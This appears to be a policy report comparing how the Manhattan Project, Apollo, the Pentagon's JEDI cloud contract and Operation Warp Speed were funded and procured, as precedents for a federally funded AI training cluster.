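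As with the Manhattan Project, most of the money for a training cluster would buy an industrial plant. The cluster is less risky, because companies have already built clusters near a gigawatt and know what they cost. But Groves could shift money from a disappointing process to a better one on his own judgment. A modern program manager would have much less freedom to do that, because the fiscal 2026 defense act includes legally binding tables of project-by-project adjustments.

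### Apollo's yearly votes

The Soviet Union put the first human in orbit in April 1961. On May 25, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the moon by the end of the decade. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* quotes him calling it "a course which will last for many years and carry very heavy costs". He put the cost at $531 million extra in the first year and $7 billion to $9 billion over five years.

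The table covers all of NASA, in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The outlays come from the White House budget office's historical tables. At the time, fiscal years began on July 1.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Outlays | Share of federal outlays | Share of GDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1961 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1962 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 1963 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
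| 1964 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 1965 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| 1966 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| 1967 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| 1968 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 1969 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 1970 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 1.9% | 0.4% |

NASA's budget also paid for satellites, planetary probes and aeronautics research. Spending on Apollo alone peaked in fiscal 1966 at $3.0 billion, which was 2.2 percent of federal outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service. So Apollo and the Manhattan Project took about the same share of GDP at their peaks. Berg and Ho based their figure of $244 billion a year on NASA's whole budget, which was 0.8 percent of GDP. A project with only Apollo's share would get about half that much, and their calculation would give a training run half as large.

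Estimates of Apollo's total cost depend on what they include. The Congressional Research Service uses $19.4 billion, while NASA reported $25.4 billion to Congress in 1973, according to the reference article *Budget of NASA*. Casey Dreier, who compiled the accounts for The Planetary Society, calculates $28.0 billion by adding related work such as Project Gemini, the two-man flights used to prepare for Apollo.

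### From decision to the first $1 billion

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | December 1942, Roosevelt's final approval | May 1961, Kennedy's speech |
| First $1 billion | Second half of 1944: under two years | August 1961 for all of NASA: under three months. Fiscal 1964 for Apollo alone: two to three years |
| Peak | 1944: about two years | Fiscal 1965 for appropriations and 1966 for outlays: three to five years |

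The Manhattan Project looks slower if the count starts in October 1941, when Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead with research, because it then took almost three years to spend $1 billion. But $1 billion was a much larger share of the economy in 1944 than in 1961, and the same share today would be more than $130 billion.

Kennedy's three months are the fastest time in the table but the least useful guide for AI, because NASA already existed and its appropriations bill was already moving through Congress. President Dwight Eisenhower had requested about $1.1 billion for the agency before he left office. Kennedy added to that request and signed the bill on August 17. An AI program might move as quickly if it could enlarge an existing account at the right moment in the budget cycle, but a program that needed a new agency would have to create it first.

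Apollo's funding also took time to build up. According to NASA, Apollo itself had received less than $0.8 billion by the middle of 1963, two years after Kennedy's 1961 speech. It received about $2.3 billion the next year, when contractors had designs to build.

### Why Congress kept paying, and when it stopped

The United States started Apollo out of fear of the Soviet Union, and contracts helped keep the program going. Albert Thomas, a congressman from Houston, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote NASA's appropriations, and in September 1961 the agency chose Houston for its new human spaceflight center. Robert Kerr of Oklahoma chaired the Senate's space committee. Lyndon Johnson of Texas had promoted the space program as a senator and defended it as vice president and president. Rocket work went to Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, the launch site was in Florida, and the largest spacecraft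 contracts went to companies in California and New York. At the peak, according to *Budget of NASA*, the agency had more than 34,000 employees and paid for 375,000 contractors in industry and universities.

A training cluster would have trouble winning broad support in Congress. Most of the money would buy chips and servers, mainly from a few companies that have the chips made in Taiwan, and the site would employ far fewer people once construction ended. Dividing the cluster among several states would help, but it would make a single large training run harder.

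Apollo had less public support than its budget suggests. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 1961, 58 percent opposed spending $40 billion to send a man to the moon and 33 percent were in favor. The historian Roger Launius, who collected polls from the period, found that majorities through most of the 1960s did not think Apollo was worth its cost, with the landing in July 1969 as the main exception. Congress funded it anyway, so weak public support alone would not rule out a large AI program. But it left NASA with little protection once its political backers had other priorities.

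Congress made its first deep cut to a NASA budget request for fiscal 1964, when it provided $5.1 billion of the $5.7 billion Kennedy had sought. From 1966 the war in Vietnam and Johnson's social programs competed for the same money, and in 1968 Congress made spending cuts a condition of raising taxes for the war. NASA's appropriations fell every year from fiscal 1966 through the first landing. By then NASA had bought most of the factories, launch pads and rockets it needed, so it could finish on a smaller budget. But it canceled the last three planned missions, and in its fiscal 1974 proposal it wrote that "funding is not required" for Apollo, as quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

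For an AI project, how the budget changes over time matters as much as its peak. Apollo's budget grew for about five years and then declined. A project that bought one cluster and carried out one training run could fit within that pattern, but a government laboratory that had to keep up with the frontier could not, because it would need new chips just as support began to fade.

### How well the analogy holds

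The Manhattan Project was funded while taxes covered less than half of federal spending. In fiscal 1944 the government spent about $91 billion, some $80 billion of it on the war, and borrowed what taxes didn't cover, so another 1 percent of spending was easy to add. Apollo could not be folded into wartime spending on that scale, but Kennedy inherited a manageable budget. The debt held by the public was about 44 percent of GDP and falling, less than half of today's ratio, and deficits stayed near or below 1 percent of GDP until fiscal 1968.

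The larger change since Apollo is that Congress now votes each year on a much smaller share of federal spending. This discretionary spending fell from about two-thirds of outlays in fiscal 1962 to about a quarter today because mandatory spending has grown, mostly on social insurance, health and retirement programs, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context*. NASA's 4.4 percent of all outlays in 1966 was about 7 percent of discretionary spending. The same share of outlays today would be about $310 billion, or roughly a sixth of discretionary spending, and other agencies would have to give up far more to make room for it.

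Supporters of a federal AI project could fairly argue that the economy can bear the added spending, since Congress has chosen a smaller military than it funded during the Cold War. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts its proposed defense budget for fiscal 2027 at 3.22 percent of GDP, well below the Cold War average and the roughly 9 percent spent around 1961. Adding 0.4 points for AI would still leave defense spending low by that standard. But Cold War voters accepted the larger military before social programs and interest payments grew to their present size. Congress would now have to cut these, raise taxes or borrow more to return to Cold War levels of defense spending.

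The two projects also had no private competitors buying plutonium plants or moon rockets on this scale. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for what it developed. It could hire the best engineers and take up its suppliers' capacity. A federal AI project would face companies that already spend more than it would, and it would have to outbid them, hire them or force them to let its orders go first. Their experience would make the project easier to build, whereas Groves had no experienced plutonium supplier to turn to. But their presence weakens the case for federal funding, because members of Congress can ask why taxpayers should fund something that investors are already funding.

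People cite these two projects because they succeeded, but a similar federal effort in energy technology had worse results. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the government spent $118 billion on that effort over 35 years, compared with $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the Manhattan Project, all in 2008 dollars. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference in results partly to goals. It was easy to tell whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had come home, but energy programs had to serve supply, price and the environment at once, and the technology had to sell. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created to support large fuel plants, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. "Artificial general intelligence" has no equally clear test of success, and most of the value of a powerful model would come from wide use, as with energy technology. A project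 with a specific military task, such as a model for defending government networks, would have a clearer goal and customer.

### Hiding the money today

At its peak, the Manhattan Project used about 1.2 percent of military spending. The same share of the Senate Appropriations Committee's $1.07 trillion defense bill for fiscal 2027 would be about $13 billion. This would pay for a third of a gigawatt of data center capacity in a year, which is useful but far from the frontier.

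The government also now publishes its total intelligence spending, which it kept secret in 1944. This spending is divided between a national program, which pays for the Central Intelligence Agency and for strategic intelligence elsewhere in the government, and a military program, which pays for intelligence that supports the armed forces. A 2007 law requires the director of national intelligence to publish the total appropriation for the national program within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget* lists $73.3 billion for the national program and $27.8 billion for the military program in fiscal 2025, or $101.1 billion together. A project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would cost $122 billion a year, more than both programs combined.

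Even a single $30 billion cluster would show up in the totals if Congress funded it in one year. The largest annual increase since 2007 was $9.8 billion, in fiscal 2023. But the government can raise a secret budget considerably without saying why. The military program received $30.9 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has requested $50.0 billion. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* attributes the total only to the secretary's "strategic priorities". The $19.1 billion increase would pay for half a gigawatt. Nothing public links it to AI, but it shows roughly how much a classified request can grow in a year. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National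 Intelligence Program* (2026) puts the request for the national program at $81.9 billion.

Secrecy within Congress has become harder to keep in some ways. Each chamber has had a permanent intelligence committee since the 1970s, and agencies can spend money on intelligence only if Congress has specifically authorized it. The amounts are in a classified schedule that has the force of law, as the *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* from the Senate Intelligence Committee confirms for fiscal 2026. The accompanying *Senate Report 119-51* describes limits on moving national program money to other uses. An official today could not quietly draw on a general production fund as Patterson did. Dozens of members and staff, including some who write the bills, can read the secret figures.

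For the Pentagon's most sensitive special access programs, the secretary of defense can withhold details from the usual reports and inform only the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees. That is about a dozen members of Congress, not many more than knew about the atomic bomb. The money still has to come from an appropriation, and the full committees would want to know why a classified budget line had grown by billions.

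A government could call a gigawatt site an ordinary commercial data center, but it could not conceal the site itself. Engel heard about Oak Ridge because thousands of people were working there, and Epoch AI now tracks private data centers through satellite images and permits. A rented run would be much easier to hide because the machines would already be on a company's land and the bill would be a small part of the intelligence budget. Renting a one-gigawatt cluster for 100 days would cost $2.3 billion plus the company's profit, or between 2 and 3 percent of that budget in fiscal 2025.

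## The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract and the rules of federal procurement

An agency with the money to rent a computing cluster must still follow procurement law before it can sign a contract. The Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy large-scale computing was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Officials began planning it in September 2017, chose Microsoft in October 2019 and canceled it in July 2021 while Amazon was challenging the award in court. A replacement contract with four companies followed in December 2022, more than five years after planning began.

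### From a requirement to an award

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires "full and open competition" for most federal contracts, which means any capable supplier may make an offer. The Federal Acquisition Regulation turns that law and others into detailed procedures for executive agencies.

An agency first defines its requirement and does market research, often by publishing a request for information, to learn what suppliers can provide. The agency then issues a solicitation describing the work and the criteria for choosing a winner. Companies submit proposals, officials evaluate them against those criteria, and a contracting officer makes the award. A company can file a bid protest against the terms of the solicitation or against the award.

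The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense’s JEDI Cloud Program* gives most of the dates for the procurement. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered faster adoption of cloud computing in a memorandum of September 13, 2017, and the Pentagon issued a request for information in October. It published two draft solicitations the next spring, received more than 1,500 comments on them, and issued the final version on July 26, 2018, ten months after the memorandum. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle submitted proposals by the October deadline. Google did not bid, citing a possible conflict with its corporate principles and the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier.

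The evaluation took another year. Officials began with seven pass-or-fail tests. For example, bidders needed at least three data centers 150 miles or more apart, and had to show that the Pentagon's unclassified work would not take up most of their commercial capacity. A solicitation for a training run would need almost the opposite capacity test, because the run would occupy nearly the whole cluster. By early April 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft remained, and officials compared their technical plans, prices, use of small businesses and live demonstrations.

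The $10 billion was only a ceiling. Under this type of contract, the government sets terms and a maximum value, then places orders as needed. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD’s Cloud Strategy and the JEDI Cloud Procurement* (2019) reports that the Pentagon guaranteed the winner $1 million and expected to spend about $210 million in the first two years. Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1, at $1.25 billion a month, would reach JEDI's ten-year ceiling in eight months.

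### The limit on large awards to one company

The law at the time barred the Pentagon from giving one company an order-based contract worth more than $112 million unless a senior official found that an exception applied. For JEDI, the Pentagon used the exception for contracts that set a firm price for every order in advance.

The Pentagon also wanted the contract to keep up with the technology for ten years, so it included clauses to lower its prices whenever the supplier's public prices fell and to let it add new services at prices set later. Oracle challenged the contract in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. The court saw a contradiction between fixed prices and the clause on new services. Prices for services that nobody has yet identified "are not, by definition, fixed or established at the time of contracting", the judge wrote. Oracle still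 lost, because it admitted that it failed the data center test and so could not show that other errors had harmed it. A bidder that had passed the test might have won on this point.

A single-company contract for an AI cluster could run into the same problem. Chip performance per dollar has been growing by 49 percent a year, and JEDI took 25 months from memorandum to award. At that rate, hardware specified at the start would deliver less than half as much computing per dollar as hardware on sale at the end. The contract would need a clause allowing newer chips, and pricing those chips later would weaken the case for the fixed-price exception.

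### Two places to protest

A company can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

A protest at GAO usually triggers an automatic stay, which prevents the agency from awarding the contract while the protest is pending. After an award, the agency must stop the work if GAO notifies it of the protest within 10 days of the award or within five days of a required debriefing, in which officials explain the decision to a losing bidder. GAO has 100 days to decide. The head of the contracting activity can override the stay by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances do not allow the delay or, after an award, that continuing the work is in the government's best interests. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always accept its recommendations.

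A protest in court does not automatically pause the work, and the court has no deadline for deciding it. A company that wants to stop the work must persuade a judge to issue an injunction. Judges defer heavily to procurement officials and set aside a decision only if it lacks a rational basis or clearly breaks the law. A company that loses at GAO can still go to court. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress was concerned enough about such "second bite at the apple" protests to order a study of them.

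Oracle challenged the procurement both at GAO and in court. GAO denied its protests on November 14, 2018, and dismissed IBM's in December. In court, Oracle argued that the pass-or-fail tests were too restrictive and that three former Pentagon employees, two of whom later worked for Amazon, had skewed the process. Investigators found individual breaches of ethics rules but no effect on the competition, and Oracle lost in July 2019. These early protests probably caused little delay. The Pentagon kept evaluating proposals throughout and, when Oracle lost, still expected to make the award in August.

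The administration itself caused the next delay. In July 2019 President Donald Trump said he would ask the Pentagon to look closely at the contract because of complaints about Amazon. The new secretary of defense, Mark Esper, ordered a review, and the Pentagon awarded the contract to Microsoft on October 25.

Amazon sued in November, alleging errors in the evaluation and claiming that the president's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, had influenced the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Amazon's Protest of DoD's JEDI Cloud Computing Contract* (2020) explains that such claims are hard to win because a company alleging bad faith generally has to show that officials specifically intended to harm it. But on February 13, 2020, the court barred the Pentagon from proceeding with the contract while the case continued, which required a finding that Amazon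 was likely to succeed on the merits.

The parties asked for a quick ruling, but the case was still open more than a year later. In the spring of 2021 the court refused to dismiss it, according to the law firm PilieroMazza's *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract, Takes New Direction on Cloud Procurement*. The Pentagon canceled JEDI about two months later, on July 6, nearly 17 months after the injunction. It said the contract no longer suited it because its needs had evolved and the industry had advanced.

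A contract for a frontier training run would be at least as exposed as JEDI was to a suit like Amazon's. The likely bidders are large companies with good lawyers, and if a president publicly praised or attacked one of them before the award, the losers could make much the same argument.

Congress also intervened, but it affected the schedule less. The fiscal 2019 defense appropriations act barred the Pentagon from moving data to JEDI until 90 days after it submitted a cloud strategy and a plan for tracking cloud spending. The Pentagon submitted both in January 2019, so the restriction ended long before it awarded the contract. The House Appropriations Committee then proposed to withhold money until the Pentagon explained how it would move to several suppliers.

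### The contracts that replaced JEDI

On the day it canceled JEDI, the Pentagon announced the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. It planned to approach chosen companies directly, and its market research had identified Microsoft and Amazon as able to do the work, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cancels JEDI contract* (2021). By November 2021 it had also invited Google and Oracle and hoped to make awards by the third quarter of 2022, according to GovCon Wire's *DOD Invites 4 Companies to Bid on Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability Contract* (2021). All four won contracts on December 7, 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

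The official dates for JEDI and its successors give some idea of how long large computing contracts take.

| | JEDI | Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability | Follow-on contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning begins or becomes public | September 2017 | July 2021 | By August 2025 |
| Companies can bid | July 2018 | November 2021 | September 2026 |
| Award | October 2019 | December 2022 | Planned for early fiscal 2027 |
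| Time from first date to award | 25 months | 17 months | |
| Ceiling | $10 billion | $9 billion | $21.6 billion |

The Pentagon saved only eight months by inviting four companies instead of opening the contract to everyone. Even the shorter process took more than four times as long as xAI needed to build Colossus 1. But the Pentagon gave all four companies a place on the contract, so none of them could sue over losing it.

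The first orders, in March 2023, were worth up to $3.8 million for each company, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*. Officials have since put the total at more than $3.9 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*. That total would pay for about three months of Anthropic's capacity at Colossus 1.

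The follow-on is behind schedule. In August 2025 an official of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the program, expected to invite offers between January and March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DISA to Launch JWCC Next in FY2026 Second Quarter*. The agency published the solicitation on September 8, 2026, and gave companies four weeks to respond, compared with almost eleven for JEDI. The contract runs for up to ten years and is open to US companies that operate very large commercial clouds (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). The agency hopes to attract companies beyond the current four (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*).

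An order under one of these contracts may be the fastest ordinary way to rent a cluster for training. The Pentagon would still have to let the contract holders compete for the order, but it could skip the long competition for a new contract. A losing bidder could generally protest a large order only at GAO, which has 100 days to decide. The Pentagon could also give the order to one company, which matters because a training run needs a single cluster. Renting a one-gigawatt cluster for 100 days would cost $2.3 billion or more, which probably fits under the current contract's ceiling. But the work would have to fall within the contract's scope, and the Pentagon does not seem to have placed an order anywhere near that size.

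### Buying without open competition

The Competition in Contracting Act allows seven exceptions to full and open competition. An agency generally has to justify its use of an exception in writing, and it cannot cite poor planning as the reason.

Agencies often use the exception for cases in which only one supplier can meet the need. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists a $95 million contract awarded on this basis for support of a laser detection system. For the Pentagon, the exception also covers needs that only a limited number of suppliers can meet. An official could probably use it to restrict a training contract to the few companies that have trained frontier models, but would struggle to show that only one of them could do the work. A developer that had already started a government run would have a better claim to the contract for finishing it, because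 changing suppliers would mean repeating expensive work.

The urgency exception applies when delay would seriously harm the government. The agency must still request offers from as many suppliers as is practicable, and the contract normally cannot last more than a year. A 100-day rental would fit within that limit, but building a new cluster would not. The agency would also have to explain why the need was so urgent, which would be easier after a sudden foreign breakthrough than after several years of public debate about whether to start a project.

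An agency can limit competition if revealing its needs to more suppliers would endanger national security. Classified work does not automatically qualify. A secret project might meet this test, but a program that the president had announced in a speech would be less likely to.

The public interest exception is the broadest. The head of the agency must personally decide that using it is necessary and notify Congress at least 30 days before the award. A secretary of defense could use it to choose one AI company for a national project, although a rival could still sue. Congress could make the choice safer through another exception, by passing a law that expressly authorizes the purchase from a particular company. A $30 billion cluster would need its own appropriation anyway, so lawmakers could fund it and name the company in the same act. They would have to agree on the company, however, and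 JEDI suggests that this would be difficult.

### What the rewriting of the rules has changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation down to the provisions required by law or needed for sound purchasing. Over the following months they published shorter versions of its parts, and agencies began using the new text through temporary departures from the old rules, before formal rulemaking. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth also directed the Pentagon to buy more commercial technology, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) notes.

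The new text gives contracting officers more freedom in planning purchases and comparing offers. Officials cannot repeal a law by rewriting a regulation, so the Competition in Contracting Act's duty to compete, its seven exceptions and the stay at GAO will remain until Congress changes them. The cloud follow-on is one early test of the new approach, and it came out more than five months late. Companies had much less time to respond than they did for JEDI, but most of JEDI's delays came before bidding opened or after it closed.

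### The 2025 agreements with AI companies

The Pentagon can move much faster outside these rules. In June and July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. These were other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Even so, HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract data, lists OpenAI's agreement as competed through a program solicitation.

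OpenAI's agreement began on June 16. A day later, an official promised more partnerships "in the coming weeks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The office announced the other three on July 14. CDAO (2025) presented the awards as evidence that Pentagon purchasing can move "at the speed of emerging technology".

However, the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to each company at signing, one percent of the ceiling and about 0.4 percent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Breaking Defense contrasted OpenAI's award with other large technology contracts, which often spread a huge headline figure over many years and guarantee little of it. Later records make OpenAI's award look more like those contracts. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded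 value by one dollar. The listing shows none of the remaining $198 million, though it may omit work that the Pentagon ordered from OpenAI in other ways.

Other federal AI contracts show a similar gap. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* cites a 2024 Brookings review that found $4.6 billion in potential awards but only $675 million in obligations.

The agreements also paid for applying the companies' models to the Pentagon's work, while the companies kept paying to train those models themselves. CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out tasks with limited supervision. OpenAI's examples included improving health care for service members, analyzing data on military purchases and defending computer networks. Even the full $800 million would have covered only about a third of the cost of a one-gigawatt cluster for 100 days.

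The Pentagon has continued to buy access to finished models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks, but left out Anthropic because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

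## Operation Warp Speed: emergency money and flexible contracts

In 2020 the Army ordered hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccine before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. It used other transaction agreements, the same type of agreement the Pentagon used for its much smaller AI deals in 2025. The orders were part of Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The program aimed to deliver 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, according to the HHS fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first vaccine on December 11, 2020, less than ten months after the White House first asked Congress for money.

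### From the first request to a vaccine

In late January and early February 2020, HHS drew $105 million from an existing reserve for infectious diseases and told Congress it might move up to $136 million from other accounts. On February 24, the White House asked for $1.25 billion in new money and estimated the total need at about $2.5 billion, including funds it wanted to repurpose. Congress provided $7.8 billion. The House passed the bill 415 to 2 on March 4, the day members introduced it, and the Senate passed it 96 to 1 the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2020 (P.L. 116-123)*.

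The next large request grew even more. The administration sought $45 billion, and after four days of private talks between Senate leaders and the Treasury secretary, the CARES Act contained about $340 billion in appropriations, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2020). The full relief package was worth more than $2 trillion. The Senate passed it 96 to 0 on March 25, and the House passed it by voice vote two days later (AAMC, *Washington Highlights*).

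| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the first request |
|---|---|---:|
| March 6 | First emergency law | 11 |
| March 27 | CARES Act | 32 |
| May 15 | Launch of Operation Warp Speed | 81 |
| July | Army orders 100 million doses from Pfizer | About 150 |
| December 11 | FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | 291 |
| December 18 | FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 298 |

Operation Warp Speed was an initiative of the Trump administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). Congress never passed a law to create it, and officials launched it with money Congress had already approved.

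### Emergency money with few conditions

Congress designated the 2020 vaccine money as emergency spending. Federal law capped discretionary spending at the time, but emergency spending is exempt from such caps (Federal Bar Association, 2020), so appropriators did not have to cut other programs to make room. Budget law defines an emergency as sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary, but Congress decides what qualifies. In 1999 it applied the label to the 2000 census, which the Constitution requires every ten years. Congress could do the same for an AI project if enough members wanted to, though the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

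The appropriations were also unusually broad. Sekar, Bodie and colleagues (2021), in *U.S. Public Health Service*, count $53.4 billion for "medical countermeasures and surge capacity", which covered tests, treatments, vaccines, supplies and extra hospital capacity. Congress provided $3.4 billion of this in the first law, $27.0 billion in the CARES Act and $22.9 billion in a law of December 27, 2020. The money remained available until September 2024. HHS could largely decide how much went to vaccines, and its secretary could move money between certain accounts after giving the appropriations committees ten days' notice.

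HHS needed the flexibility because the CARES Act reserved only $3.5 billion for the office that develops and buys vaccines. The administration described Operation Warp Speed as a $10 billion program, but by the autumn of 2020 its budget had grown to as much as $18 billion, according to The Fiscal Times's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Officials took money from other health programs until Congress reserved another $19.7 billion in the December law, after the FDA had authorized two vaccines. In August, HHS moved $6 billion out of the Strategic National Stockpile's allotment for protective gear, ventilators and testing supplies, a transfer that came to light in a footnote on page 135 of a GAO report.

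Even so, the program was running out of money by late summer. Officials then turned to the Provider Relief Fund, according to The Week's *The Trump administration reportedly quietly funded Operation Warp Speed*, which relies on the health news site STAT. Congress had created the fund to compensate hospitals and doctors for the pandemic's costs. HHS lawyers approved the use of $10 billion. By spending directly from the fund instead of transferring the money, officials avoided the ten days' notice, The Independent reported. Rosa DeLauro, then chair of the House Appropriations Committee, criticized them for diverting billions "instead of submitting a request to Congress". Russell Vought, the former White House budget director, replied that the administration had made all the notifications the law required.

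The objections had little practical effect. The Biden administration later shifted almost $7 billion more from the same fund, according to Fierce Healthcare. But much of the money may never have gone to vaccines. GAO found that HHS had set aside $14.8 billion of the fund for vaccines and treatments by August 2021 but obligated only $6.5 billion, and by December the amount set aside had fallen to $8 billion, according to KFF's *Funding for Health Care Providers During the Pandemic*. Officials seem to have used the hospital fund partly as a reserve that let them sign contracts before Congress approved more money.

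The appropriations were so broad that the program has no single agreed cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) reports that HHS had allocated $40.0 billion to vaccine work, including distribution, and obligated $31.9 billion by the end of August 2021. At $38 billion a gigawatt, those obligations would pay for a cluster of about 840 megawatts. HHS took 18 months to commit that much, while Amazon spent more than twice as much on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026.

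### Agreements outside the usual rules

An agency needs authority from Congress to sign an "other transaction" agreement. The Pentagon's authority covers research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, production that follows a successful prototype. Officials and companies negotiate payment, cancellation and intellectual property terms from scratch, without the clauses that ordinary procurement rules require. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) reports at least $12.5 billion in such agreements for the pandemic by March 2021, including $8.9 billion for seven vaccine agreements. The Army treated its vaccine orders as prototype projects, and Pfizer had to deliver 100 million doses to complete its project.

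The Army signed four of the vaccine agreements through a consortium of organizations interested in medical defense. In 2016 it had signed a 20-year base agreement with the consortium, worth up to $10 billion. A private firm, Advanced Technology International, manages the consortium. When the Army needs a product, it sends the firm a request. The firm distributes the request to the members, collects their proposals and checks that the paperwork is complete. The Army then chooses the winner. Since the base agreement already contains the general terms, the two sides only have to negotiate the details of the project. The Army took an average of 45 days to sign the four vaccine agreements and one treatment agreement this way.

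The median time from solicitation to award was 54 days across six vaccine agreements, although one took about eight months. GAO had earlier found a median of nearly ten months for 11 Pentagon prototype agreements, and the same stage took 15 months for JEDI. Both medians come from small samples.

The type of agreement explains only part of the speed. The 11 earlier agreements were also exempt from ordinary procurement rules, yet they were slow. Moderna worked under ordinary procurement contracts, worth $5.3 billion by March 2021, and its vaccine was authorized a week after Pfizer's. The CARES Act also saved time by letting the Pentagon approve large agreements at a lower level and notify Congress after signing them, instead of 30 days before. To move faster, officials made awards to Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca before settling terms such as total cost, and negotiations finished only in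 December. HHS also borrowed the Army's contracting staff because its own could not handle the volume. A new AI office with few experienced contracting officers would probably have to borrow staff too.

### What Pfizer's order paid for

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet if the seller delivers it to an agreed standard. The government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer at $19.50 each, for a total of $1.95 billion. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), the government would pay only after the FDA had authorized or licensed the vaccine, and only as doses arrived. The government did not fund Pfizer's research, clinical trials or factories. If Pfizer had abandoned the vaccine over poor safety or efficacy results, the government could have ended the agreement at no cost.

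The other five companies received some federal money for development and could collect payments for reaching milestones before authorization. Each of the orders below was for 100 million doses.

| Company | Order signed in 2020 | Value, billions of dollars | Payment before authorization | US authorization by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Pfizer | July | 1.95 | No | December 11 |
| Novavax | July | 1.6 | Yes | None |
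| Sanofi | July | 1.8 | Yes | None |
| Moderna | August | 1.2 | Yes | December 18 |
| Janssen | August | 1.0 | Yes | February 27 |
| AstraZeneca | October | 1.2 | Yes | None |

Moderna's base price was $12.25 a dose, much lower than Pfizer's, but HHS had already awarded the company $430 million in April for trials and other development work. Moderna also earned a bonus of $3 a dose for receiving authorization before January 31, 2021. Together, the order, the April award and the bonus came to about $1.96 billion, almost exactly the value of Pfizer's order. The main difference was who would have lost money if the vaccine had failed. Pfizer was large enough to carry that risk, whereas officials said that interim payments helped Moderna's cash flow.

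The government expected some failures and spread its orders over three vaccine technologies. Companies also overlapped steps they would normally take one after another, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes. By late March 2021, three of the six vaccines still had no US authorization, and the government had ordered $4.6 billion worth of those three.

### What the government gave up

Because Pfizer had taken no development money, it also gave the government less control. The other five companies let federal officials into their factories to watch for problems, but Pfizer's agreement did not provide for this. The five also accepted a clause that if a company went bankrupt or chose to stop making its vaccine, it must license the formula and know-how to another manufacturer, which would produce doses for the government. Pentagon negotiators could not get Pfizer to accept this clause.

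Even where it applied, the clause was narrow. The government could not use it if a company had quality problems or sharply raised its price, or if officials wanted a second company to make more doses. Officials relied on competition between vaccines to keep prices down, which seems to have worked with Pfizer, whose next 200 million doses cost $4 billion, or $20 each.

The flexible agreements also made spending harder to follow. The federal contract database showed $7.2 billion going to Advanced Technology International, which kept about 0.12 percent and passed nearly all the rest to five drug companies. Agencies had failed to label another $1.6 billion correctly. GAO also warned that consortium managers do work closely related to awarding contracts, which calls for extra oversight that neither Pentagon nor HHS policies required. It made 14 recommendations, and the agencies accepted 11.

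### Whether AI could get the same treatment

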